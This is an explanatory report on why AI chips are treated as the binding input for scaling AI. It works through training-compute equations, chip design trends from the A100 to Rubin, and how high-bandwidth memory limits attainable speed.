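# Why chips are treated as the binding input for scaling AI and supercomputers

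## What does it mean to call chips the binding input?

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic that artificial intelligence runs on. Companies connect tens of thousands of them to train AI models and run them for users, and many scientific supercomputers use closely related chips. Many people in industry and government believe that the supply of these chips limits how fast AI can grow more than the supply of electricity, money or good ideas does. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI, calls them "the most important physical input" to training and deploying AI systems.

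Economists call an input *binding* if more of it would raise output while more of the other inputs alone would not. Whether an input is binding can change from year to year and differ between machines. Testing for this requires a few terms and one equation.

### Training compute and the chips that supply it

A modern AI model is a neural network, in practice a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, developers feed it text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust the numbers so that its predictions improve. This requires arithmetic on decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total used to train a model is its *training compute*. FLOP/s is the number of these operations that a chip or machine performs each second.

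According to Our World in Data, the highest estimated total for any model is about 9.4×10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The real record may be higher, because about half of the notable models in the underlying database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Comparisons between sources also depend on how each one counts operations. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two FLOP, to match the way chip makers state speeds.

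Outsiders can estimate training compute from the model itself. The European Commission (2025), whose guidelines for AI developers use training compute as a regulatory threshold, gives an approximation for common language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that developers cut text into. The six is roughly the number of FLOP per parameter for each token, with two on the way forward through the network and four on the way back, when the training program works out the corrections. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports a model that uses 35 billion parameters on any one token and learned from 30 trillion tokens in its main training phase. The formula puts that phase, which the company ran on some 8,000 Nvidia chips, at about 6.3×10^24 FLOP. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 150 times larger.

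Developers pay for such totals because more compute lets them train larger models on more data, and the results have improved in a fairly regular way. Microsoft AI fits the pattern with a standard formula, a *scaling law*:

L = A × C^(−α) + E

L is the model's error at predicting text it has not seen, A and α are constants the researchers fit to a series of smaller models, and E is a floor that no amount of compute removes. Each tenfold increase in compute, C, shrinks the part of the error above the floor by the same proportion. Steady improvement therefore requires compute to grow by a constant factor each year, and a developer who only adds the same number of chips every year will see smaller gains each time.

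Test scores, which are a closer measure of usefulness than prediction error, have also risen with training compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 2.2 times the odds of a correct answer, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Other factors also matter, so Microsoft AI's June 2026 keynote, *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), went too far in claiming that "Intelligence is now a function of compute." Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, point out that OpenAI's GPT-5 beat its predecessor GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI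 probably trained it with less compute.

An AI chip, or accelerator, supplies compute by doing many of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. An accelerator's *logic die* is the piece of silicon that calculates. *High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data quickly. *Advanced packaging* is the manufacturing step that joins the two in one unit. Outside the package, the *interconnect*, made up of links and switches, carries data between chips and between servers.

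Factories make logic dies on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that are typically 300 mm across, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. Each generation of the manufacturing process is called a *process node* and is named in nanometres, such as 3 nm. The number no longer matches the size of any one feature on the chip, but a newer node generally fits more transistors, the tiny switches that carry out computations, into the same area.

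### The throughput equation

Training compute can also be worked out from the hardware. The European Commission gives the formula, which in words reads:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most FLOP/s one chip could perform in theory. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real job achieves on average, and time is the length of the run in seconds.

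Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took 5×10^26 FLOP. A machine with 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s (close to the 989 trillion that the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100), would do 10^20 operations a second at full speed and 4×10^19 at 40% utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a run the size of Grok 4's would take 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days, and one the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take about 272 days.

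The 40% figure is realistic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes it for large runs, and Epoch AI puts the usual range at 30–50%. Chips fall short of their peak mainly because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Smaller projects can do much worse. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model trained on older Nvidia A100 chips, gives an average of 21% for the main training stage, with 31% in the best stretches. A later stage averaged only about 8%. The main stage took 235,000 chip-hours, but would have taken about 123,000 at 40%.

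A developer who wants more training compute thus has four things to increase. Epoch AI has estimated how fast each of them grew for the largest models from 2018 on:

| Factor | Growth per year | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | supply, money, power |
| Peak speed of each chip | 1.41× | chip design and manufacturing |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | product cycles, at about nine months |
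| Utilisation | about 1.1× | cannot exceed 100% |

The figure for utilisation growth comes from only 22 models, and its uncertainty range includes zero. Even perfect utilisation would shorten the 145-day run only to 58 days, a one-time 2.5-fold gain.

Competition sets a softer limit on how long a training run can last. A run that starts today is tied to today's methods and, for the most part, today's chips. A rival who starts later gets better ones and may finish on the same day with a better model. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that each year's hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation per dollar as the last. In a simple model of this tradeoff, a run of T years that must end on a fixed date has a value proportional to T × e^(−gT), where g is the combined rate of improvement, ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year. This value is greatest at T = 1/g,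 which is 0.71 years or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch's median estimate, which has an uncertainty range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the trend since 2020 continues, the longest runs will reach the limit around 2027.

Extending the example run from 145 days to 8.6 months would give 1.8 times as much compute, and perfect utilisation would multiply that by 2.5, for a combined gain of about 4.5 times. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Using up all the slack in time and utilisation would therefore provide less than one year of growth at the recent pace. Sustained growth has to come from more chips or faster chips. This is the strongest simple reason for treating chips as the binding input, though it concerns only the size of training runs and doesn't explain what limits the number of chips.

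The four factors also affect one another. Using more chips on one job means moving more data between them. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, utilisation falls when a three-month run exceeds about 2×10^28 FLOP, because moving the data then takes longer than the arithmetic.

### The rule of the scarcest input

A working data centre needs chips, and each chip needs memory, packaging and electricity in more or less fixed amounts. Suppose a company has power for 100,000 chips, packaging capacity for 90,000 and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 80,000. It can run only 80,000 chips, because HBM is the binding input. Adding power or packaging capacity would not raise that number. Adding HBM would, but only up to 90,000, where packaging binds. If the company expanded both HBM and packaging, power would bind at 100,000.

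In this example, "chips are the binding input" and "HBM is the binding input" are both true. Finished chips are scarcer than the power to run them, and they are scarce because HBM is scarce. Much apparent disagreement about bottlenecks arises because some people name the finished product and others name the component that limits its supply.

Agronomists call the rule Liebig's law of the minimum, under which a crop grows only as much as its scarcest nutrient allows. A Stanford University calculator, described in its own notes as a toy for teaching, applies the rule to AI. It uses yearly growth rates of 45% for chip production, 35% for interconnect, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy, and treats energy as the bottleneck because it grows slowest. But the slowest-growing input is not always the scarcest one today. If the power in the example grows 15% a year and the high-bandwidth memory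 (HBM) 28%, HBM remains scarcer than power for about two years.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an older forecast, used a more careful form of the method. It estimated the largest training run that each constraint alone would allow. For a data-centre campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts, the estimate was between 10^28 and 3×10^29 FLOP. The weakness of this method is that when two inputs have ceilings this uncertain and their ranges overlap, it does not show which input binds.

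The rule is strict only where inputs combine in fixed proportions, as when no amount of electricity can make up for missing memory. The factors in the throughput equation multiply, so half as many chips can do the same work by running twice as long, up to the nine-month limit. Most real choices fall between these two cases. A company short of power can buy more efficient chips; by Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020. A company short of chips can keep old ones in service or put more effort into better algorithms. When such substitutions are possible, several inputs can each raise output a little, so it makes more sense to ask how much an extra dollar spent on each would achieve than to look for a single bottleneck.

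How far a developer can exchange one input for another depends on the time allowed. Within a week, its stock of chips is fixed, and it can get more computation only from better software or a longer run. Within a year, it can buy more chips if suppliers have them. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS, and Epoch AI gives three to five years as the planning time for an actor willing to pay for new power stations. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait, which would push a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Memory might be the binding input this winter and power stations in 2030, so the claim that chips are the bottleneck is incomplete without a date.

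### Three meanings of "binding"

Engineers usually look for the constraint within a single machine, where the part that reaches its limit first on a given job caps the speed. They identify that part by measuring how the machine spends its time, and it may not be the part that calculates. *EngGPT2* describes post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training, as work that arithmetic speed does not limit, because it involves generating text step by step, frequent synchronisation and small batches. A chip with a faster logic die but the same memory and links would have helped little there.

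When buyers and investors call chips the binding input, they mean that customers want more than suppliers can deliver at current prices, as shown by prices and waiting times. Epoch AI judged HBM to be perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. Supply can still grow during a shortage, and the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. A market shortage of HBM also does not show that memory is what slows any particular computing job.

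Governments often use the word in yet another sense, to mean the power to withhold supply. A *chokepoint* is a step in the supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can deny it to others. Epoch AI lists the main ones for AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, three companies make most HBM, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. The relevant evidence is the number of suppliers, the laws that apply to them and the years a rival would need to replace them.

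An input can be a chokepoint without being scarce, as when a sole supplier has plenty in stock. Electricity can be very scarce in one region even though no foreign state could cut it off. Export controls can also keep buyers from getting chips that factories are able to make. In April 2025 the United States extended its controls to the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold specifically for the Chinese market, and the limit for customers in China was a legal one until the rules loosened later that year.

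## How does a logic chip set the ceiling on calculations per second?

The peak speed in the throughput equation is itself a product of three numbers:

peak speed = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × clock rate

An arithmetic unit multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which counts as two FLOP. A clock signal keeps the chip's circuits in step, and on each tick, or cycle, every busy unit completes a fixed number of these multiply-adds. NVIDIA's A100, an AI chip introduced in 2020, has 108 cores with four matrix units in each, and every matrix unit does 256 multiply-adds per cycle (NVIDIA, 2020). That comes to 110,592 multiply-adds, or 221,184 FLOP, per cycle. At the chip's top clock rate of 1.41 billion cycles a second (1.41 GHz), that gives 312 trillion FLOP/s, the speed on the specification sheet.

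Specification sheets often list a second, higher speed marked "sparse". Since the A100, NVIDIA's matrix units have been able to skip half the work when two of every four parameters are zero, which doubles the nominal speed. Developers can prune a finished model to fit this pattern with little loss of accuracy, but in 2020 NVIDIA still described sparse training without such a loss as a research problem. The speeds below therefore exclude this doubling ("dense" speeds) unless marked otherwise.

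### Why matrix units do so much more arithmetic

A general-purpose processor, or CPU, works through a list of instructions, most of which handle one number or a short row of numbers. The core has to fetch, decode and schedule each instruction, read its inputs and store the result. Ordinary software also jumps unpredictably between instructions, so CPU designers use many transistors to guess which instruction comes next and to keep recently used data close by. The multipliers take up only a small part of the core.

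Neural networks spend most of their arithmetic on multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. This work needs far less control circuitry because the order of the steps never changes and each number is used in many multiplications. Multiplying two 8×8 matrices takes 512 multiply-adds on 128 input numbers. A core that did them one at a time would read two factors and a running total for each, or 1,536 numbers. A matrix unit reads each input once or a few times and does a whole block of multiply-adds under a single instruction. On the A100, one matrix instruction for 64-bit numbers replaces eight ordinary ones. Google's TPUs go further, using large grids of multiply-add cells that pass numbers directly to their neighbours.

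The A100 has both ordinary cores and matrix units on one die. On 16-bit numbers, the ordinary cores reach 78 trillion FLOP/s and the matrix units reach 312 trillion, four times as much. On the 2022 H100, the matrix units are about eight times as fast as the ordinary cores. A CPU would do worse than a GPU's ordinary cores, because those cores share their control circuits among many arithmetic units.

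### Smaller transistors and the heat limit

Adding arithmetic units to a chip takes more transistors, and for decades chip makers made room for them mainly by shrinking each transistor. *Moore's law* is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. NVIDIA's largest dies held 54 billion transistors in 2020, 80 billion in 2022, 104 billion in 2024 and 168 billion in 2026, all in roughly the same area. That is a 3.1-fold increase in six years, compared with the eightfold increase expected under Moore's law.

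Smaller transistors once brought a second benefit, known as *Dennard scaling* after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. The power that a switching transistor turns into heat is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it must move per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock rate. Suppose a new process node makes every length 1.4 times shorter, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4. If the voltage falls by the same factor and the clock runs 1.4 times faster, each transistor gives off half as much heat. The chip then does 2.8 times as much work for the same power.

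This stopped in the mid-2000s. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage without unacceptable leakage, noise and loss of reliability, according to *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink produces 1.4 times as much heat per square millimetre at the old clock rate, and twice as much at the faster one.

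Chip makers responded by holding clock rates down and putting the extra transistors into units that work in parallel. The H100's published speed implies a clock of about 1.83 GHz, half that of the fastest desktop processors of 2004. Chip makers also let total power rise, from 400 watts for the A100 to 700 for the H100 and far more for later chips, which require liquid cooling. The heat limit also affects what designers put on a die. ServeTheHome (2026), a server hardware site, says Google decided to build separate chips for training and for running models partly to avoid "dark silicon", circuitry that takes up area and part of the power budget while doing nothing useful.

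### Shorter numbers

Designers can also get more arithmetic from the same transistors by using less precise numbers. A computer stores a decimal number as a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a *mantissa* that holds its digits. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the mantissa's length, so shorter numbers allow more multipliers on a die. They also take up less memory. NVIDIA (2022) introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP8) with the H100 and reported that it doubled speed and halved storage compared with 16-bit formats. FP8 comes in two versions, one with more exponent bits for a wider range and one with more mantissa bits for greater precision.

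A 4-bit number can take at most 16 values, too few to represent a model's parameters directly. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, therefore divides the numbers into blocks of 16 and stores a shared 8-bit scale for each block. The scale adds half a bit per number, so the format cuts memory use by a factor of about 1.8 rather than 2 compared with FP8. For running finished models, NVIDIA says the difference in accuracy from FP8 is often less than about 1%. Training is more sensitive to low precision, and ServeTheHome notes that not every training step works in 4 bits, even on Google's newest training chip.

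Chips can gain only a limited amount of speed from shorter number formats. The industry went from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers within about four years, and halving the length again would leave only four possible values for each number.

### Bigger dies, then several dies

A larger die holds more units, but die size is limited. Lithography machines print a die's pattern through a mask called a *reticle*, and the largest area they can expose at once is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². NVIDIA had almost reached this *reticle limit* by 2020 with the A100, whose die measures 826 mm². The H100's die measures 814 mm². Large dies are also more likely to contain a defect. A complete A100 die has 128 cores, but NVIDIA sells it with 108 in use, so dies with a few faulty cores can still be sold.

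Chip makers get past the limit by joining several dies in one package. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, introduced in 2024, uses two dies of the maximum size, joined by a link that carries 10 terabytes a second, fast enough for software to treat them as one chip. The number of transistors in an NVIDIA package grew 6.2-fold between 2020 and 2026, doubling every 2.3 years, close to the pace of Moore's law. But half of that gain came from using twice as much silicon, and a two-die chip takes up twice as much of a wafer.

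In I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore’s Law Slows* (2025), Tony Huang, an analyst at the research firm DIGITIMES, estimates that going from the 28 nm process of the early 2010s to A16, TSMC's coming 1.6 nm process, would raise computing density about 80-fold without advanced packaging and about 320-fold with it.

### From the A100 to Rubin

The table gives dense peak speeds in petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) for NVIDIA's main AI chips. Most of the figures are NVIDIA's own, but the 16-bit speeds of the two Blackwell chips come from Epoch AI, and the power rating of Rubin, the 2026 generation, was reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*.

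| Chip | TSMC process | Transistors (dies) | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Top power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 54 billion (1) | 0.31 | none | none | 400 W |
| H100 (2022) | 4N | 80 billion (1) | 0.99 | 2 | none | 700 W |
| Blackwell (2024) | 4NP | 208 billion (2) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 1,200 W |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 4NP | 208 billion (2) | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 1,400 W |
| Rubin (2026) | 3 nm | 336 billion (2) | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 2,300 W |

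The A100 can also process 8-bit integers, at the equivalent of 0.62 petaFLOP/s, but it has no 8-bit floating-point format. The 4N and 4NP processes are closely related and about a generation older than 3 nm.

NVIDIA attributes the H100's gain in calculations per second over the A100 to four factors: 1.22 times as many cores, twice the work per core in each cycle, another doubling from the FP8 number format, and a clock about 1.3 times faster. These multiply to a gain of 6.3 times, or 3.2 times without FP8.

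Over the whole period, the gain splits more evenly. Rubin's 4-bit speed is 112 times the A100's 16-bit speed. At 16 bits, Rubin is 12.8 times as fast as the A100, and the remaining factor of 8.75 comes from moving to 4 bits. That move would account for a factor of four if speed rose in proportion to the cut in bits. The other factor of 2.2 comes from NVIDIA giving more of the newer dies to low-precision arithmetic. Blackwell Ultra is the clearest example. It has as many transistors as Blackwell and uses the same process, but it is 50% faster at 4 bits and no faster at 8 or 16. From Blackwell to Rubin, 16-bit speed and the number of transistors both rose 1.6-fold, while 8-bit and 4-bit speed rose 3.5-fold.

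A developer whose training method still needs 16-bit arithmetic therefore gets much less from Rubin than the headline figure suggests. NVIDIA advertises 50 petaFLOP/s for running models, up to five times Blackwell's speed. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* points out that this figure includes sparsity and that Blackwell's figure with sparsity is 20 petaFLOP/s, so the like-for-like gain is 2.5 times.

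Google's newest chips are individually slower. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026), the TPU 8t, built for training, peaks at 12.6 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, and the TPU 8i, built for running models, peaks at 10.1. The article reports that TSMC apparently makes both on a 2 nm process, so a newer node doesn't guarantee a faster chip. Google joins 9,600 of the training chips into one system, and at that scale each chip's speed matters less than its cost and power use.

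### Improvement per chip, per dollar and per watt

Epoch AI finds that 16-bit speed per chip has grown 36% a year across AI hardware, doubling every 2.3 years. Matrix units and shorter number formats have added further gains. NVIDIA's 12.8-fold gain over six years equals 53% a year, or 36% a year per die.

Performance per dollar has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that it rose 49% a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, it divided the combined peak speed of the chips sold, across 24 kinds, by the money spent on them. It measured speed as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a switch to shorter numbers does not by itself raise the score. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Three years of data that include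 one big product change are weak evidence of a long-run trend.

How much performance a dollar buys depends heavily on who is buying. At the end of 2025, NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra gave 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, and Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times. NVIDIA's customers pay its profit margin, while Google gets its own chips at roughly the cost of making them plus its partners' margin. A company that designs its own accelerators can therefore get more computation for its money without any advance in manufacturing. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* reports that the TPU 8i gives 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation.

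Energy efficiency has recently improved the least. Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the efficiency of leading chips at 16 bits had doubled every two years, but he wrote before Blackwell's release. Dividing the speeds in the table by maximum power gives 0.8 trillion FLOP/s per watt for the A100, 1.4 for the H100, 2.1 for Blackwell and 1.7 for Rubin. Efficiency therefore rose about 23% in the four years from the H100 to Rubin, whereas Rahman's trend would have given almost a fourfold gain. Comparing the H100 at 8 bits with Rubin at 4 bits gives a 5.3-fold gain, so on these figures most of the recent progress per watt came from low-precision arithmetic.

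Maximum power is an imperfect measure because chips usually run more efficiently somewhat below it. NVIDIA estimates that operators can fit up to 40% more Rubin chips into the same power budget by running them at more efficient settings, with little loss of speed. Its plan for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip including everything else in the building. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) says that NVIDIA now uses such a site as its unit of comparison instead of a single chip.

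Even the fastest of these rates is well below the growth of total computing capacity. Newly added capacity doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the average chip becomes 36% faster each year, the number sold has to grow about 1.8-fold. Because the two factors multiply, we can compare them on a logarithmic scale, where better chips account for about a third of the growth and more chips for two thirds. At NVIDIA's 53%, better chips would account for a little under half. These figures are rough because the sources don't all measure performance in the same way. The split was similar in a single quarter at Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google. It shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled, so each chip was on average about 1.2 times as fast. Developers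 therefore still need more wafers even as chip design improves.

### What an older node costs

A chip made on an older node holds fewer transistors and also uses more energy per operation. The A100 and H100 have dies of almost the same size, but the A100 is made on a 7 nm process and the H100 on the newer 4N. Matching one H100 at 16 bits takes 3.2 A100s, which draw about 1,270 watts compared with the H100's 700. The node accounts for only part of this difference, because NVIDIA also redesigned the cores. Blackwell uses a process closely related to the H100's, but changes in design and packaging make it 2.5 times as fast at 16 bits, with about 1.5 times as much computation per watt.

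A buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them if the work divides into parallel pieces, as most AI training does, and if enough power is available. The electricity is cheap compared with the hardware. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra 570 watts in the example cost about $400 a year, while Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025. The larger cost is buying 3.2 chips, each with its own memory, packaging and links. In late 2023, a dollar spent on A100s bought about a fifth less performance than one spent on H100s. A buyer with no alternative could tolerate that, but buyers with a choice switched quickly. Quarterly spending on the A100 fell from $830 million in the second quarter of 2023 to $190 million in the fourth, while spending on the H100 and its close variant, the H200, rose from $4.9 billion to $13.4 billion.

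Using more chips is a poorer substitute for using better ones when power is fixed. If a site's chips can draw at most 100 megawatts in total, A100s can provide only 55% as much 16-bit computation as H100s, no matter how many A100s the owner buys.

The penalty also grows with the age of the chip. For jobs that can use 4-bit numbers, one Rubin matches 112 A100s, which would draw about 45 kilowatts, some 20 times as much as the Rubin. Much of that gap comes from the A100's design, and a new 7 nm chip with 4-bit units would narrow it. Chinese makers take a similar approach, according to Huang in I-Connect007, using larger clusters and better software to make up for weaker chips. The approach becomes impractical at 28 nm. Based on Huang's density estimate, it would take about 80 full-size dies to match one made on A16, and the owner would have to house, power and connect them all.

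## Why does memory decide how much of that ceiling is reached?

A chip runs at its peak speed only if numbers reach the arithmetic units as fast as the units can use them. The logic die has little room for storage, so a language model's parameters sit in the HBM beside it and cross to the die whenever a calculation uses them. Memory can slow the chip through its *bandwidth*, in bytes per second, which limits how fast data crosses, or its *capacity*, in bytes, which limits how much data can stay close by.

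### The roofline model

In 2009, Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, proposed a simple way to tell whether arithmetic or memory limits a job:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth

*Arithmetic intensity* is the number of FLOP a job does for each byte it moves between memory and the die. Attainable speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. The intensity at which it levels off, called the balance point, equals peak speed divided by memory bandwidth. Jobs below the balance point are memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not speed them up, while jobs above it are compute-bound.

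A job's intensity is measured against main-memory traffic only, so software can raise it on the same hardware by reusing data while it is still on the die.

The paper's example is a two-core AMD processor whose balance point was about 1 FLOP per byte. Its successor could do slightly more than four times as much arithmetic with the same memory bandwidth, which raised the balance point to 4.4. A program that did one FLOP per byte gained nothing from the new chip. The H100's balance point is far higher. Its peak in 8-bit arithmetic is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s and its memory delivers 3.35 terabytes a second (TB/s), according to *Chip Specifications*, a list kept by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. A job must therefore do about 591 FLOP per byte to reach that peak.

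### A 70-billion-parameter model on one H100

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, takes up 70 GB. It writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read all 70 GB again for every token. It does about two FLOP per parameter, or 140 billion FLOP per token, which is an intensity of 2. For a single user, the limits are:

tokens per second = 3.35 TB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 48

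speed = 2 × 3.35 trillion ≈ 6.7 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.3% of peak

The arithmetic units alone could produce about 14,100 tokens a second. Real systems don't reach even the lower limit set by memory bandwidth. Satoshi Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, assumes that chips of the H100's generation achieve half their theoretical bandwidth, which would give the user 24 tokens a second.

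Operators raise the intensity by *batching*, or serving many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to every user's next token, so with B users the intensity is 2 × B, which reaches the balance point at about 295 users. Up to that number, adding users increases total output with almost no loss of speed for each user, who still gets up to 48 tokens a second. Beyond it, arithmetic becomes the limit and each user's speed falls.

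This calculation counts only the parameters, which all users share. Each conversation also needs memory of its own. For every token it has read or written, the model keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in each of its layers, and it consults them when it writes later tokens. This store is the *KV cache*. Its size per token is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

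With 16-bit numbers, the cache for Meta's Llama 3 70B takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes per token, or about 328,000. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives the cache's total size as 1.3 GB for a context of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000.

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, which leaves 10 GB once the parameters are loaded. That is enough for seven conversations of 4,000 tokens, but not for a single conversation of 128,000. Memory therefore limits the batch to seven users, at which point the chip is using about 2% of its arithmetic capacity.

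Pooling chips makes room for more users. Eight H100s in one server have 640 GB between them, enough for one copy of the model and about 425 of the short conversations, or 13 of the long ones. But even the short ones would not bring the server to its balance point, because for each new token it has to read that user's whole cache, which no other user shares. At 4,000 tokens of context, each added user requires about 140 billion FLOP of work and 1.3 GB of reading per token, so the intensity can't rise above roughly 110 FLOP per byte, less than a fifth of what full speed requires. The balance point of about 300 users is realistic only for very short conversations.

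### Training, prompts and long tasks

A chip can process all the tokens in a long prompt together because it already has them. This stage is called *prefill*, and the token-by-token stage that follows is called *decode*. A 4,000-token prompt gives an intensity of about 8,000 FLOP per byte of parameters, so prefill is normally compute-bound. *FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research design study (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025), found that the Qwen3 model needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP in decode as in prefill.

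Training resembles prefill, since the text is known in advance. Its main memory problem is capacity. The chips have to store the parameters, a correction for each one, the running averages that the training algorithm uses, and the intermediate results from the forward pass. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule of thumb of about 6 GB per billion parameters, which would limit a single H100 to training a model of about 13 billion parameters. Developers get past this limit by spreading a model over many chips. They can also discard most of the intermediate results and recompute them when needed, which cuts the memory for those results by up to a factor of five but requires about 20% more arithmetic.

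Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory capacity required, because any expert might be needed for the next token. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion for each token. In 8-bit form it takes up about 750 GB, not counting any KV cache, which Matsuoka equates to the memory of ten H100s or three of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips.

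Sparse models also make batching less effective. In a large batch, different tokens use different experts, so the chips read nearly all 744 billion parameters but do only a nineteenth of the arithmetic that a dense model of that size would need. On H100s, the balance point moves from 295 users to about 5,500. A 4,000-token prompt processed alone would also fall short of the balance point, with an intensity of about 430. Li and colleagues also report that sparsity is making prefill memory-bound.

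Reasoning models and agents put the most pressure on memory. A reasoning model may write many thousands of tokens before it answers, and each one is produced in the slow decode stage and enlarges the cache. An agent that writes software carries its history from step to step. Such long tasks now dominate the traffic of deployed models, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026). Their benchmark for coding agents has contexts of more than a million tokens, and over 95% of the stored context that the model looks up is already in the cache. Reusing it avoids much arithmetic but requires enough memory to hold it. At Llama 3 70B's rate, the cache for a million tokens takes up 328 GB.

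*Scaling the Memory Wall*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), describes operators serving reasoning models in smaller batches to save memory, which makes each token more expensive. It also notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, has the same limits because it consists largely of generating text.

| Job | What usually limits it |
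|---|---|
| Main stage of training | arithmetic, with capacity setting a minimum number of chips |
| Reading a long prompt | arithmetic, or bandwidth in very sparse models |
| Generating text for a few users | bandwidth |
| Generating text for many users with short contexts | bandwidth, then arithmetic as the batch grows |
| Long reasoning and agent tasks | capacity, which limits the batch, and bandwidth |

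### How HBM works

A stack of HBM has 8 to 16 thin memory dies on top of a *base die*, which manages the connection to the processor. Vertical metal-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, carry signals and power between the layers. The speed comes mainly from the number of wires:

bandwidth = data wires × bits per second on each wire ÷ 8

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, compare HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, with DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers. Both carry 6.4 billion bits a second on each wire, but an HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires and a DDR5 module has 64, so the stack delivers 1,638 GB/s and the module 51 GB/s.

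An ordinary circuit board cannot hold so many wires so close together. Chip makers therefore mount the stacks and the logic die on an *interposer*, a thin layer with much finer wiring. The stacks have to sit right against the logic die because longer wires would add delay and use more energy. Usually only two of the die's four edges are free for memory, as the other two carry the links to the rest of the machine, so makers add capacity by making the stacks taller.

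Ordinary memory is cheaper but much slower. Two DDR5 modules could hold the 70-billion-parameter model, but they would deliver about 1.5 tokens a second instead of 48. Matching the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack would take 32 modules, which would draw about 384 watts, compared with 40 for the stack. The low-power memory used in phones would draw about 96 watts for the same bandwidth, but the designer would still have to bring 2,048 wires to the edge of the die for each stack replaced, and a large AI chip has eight stacks.

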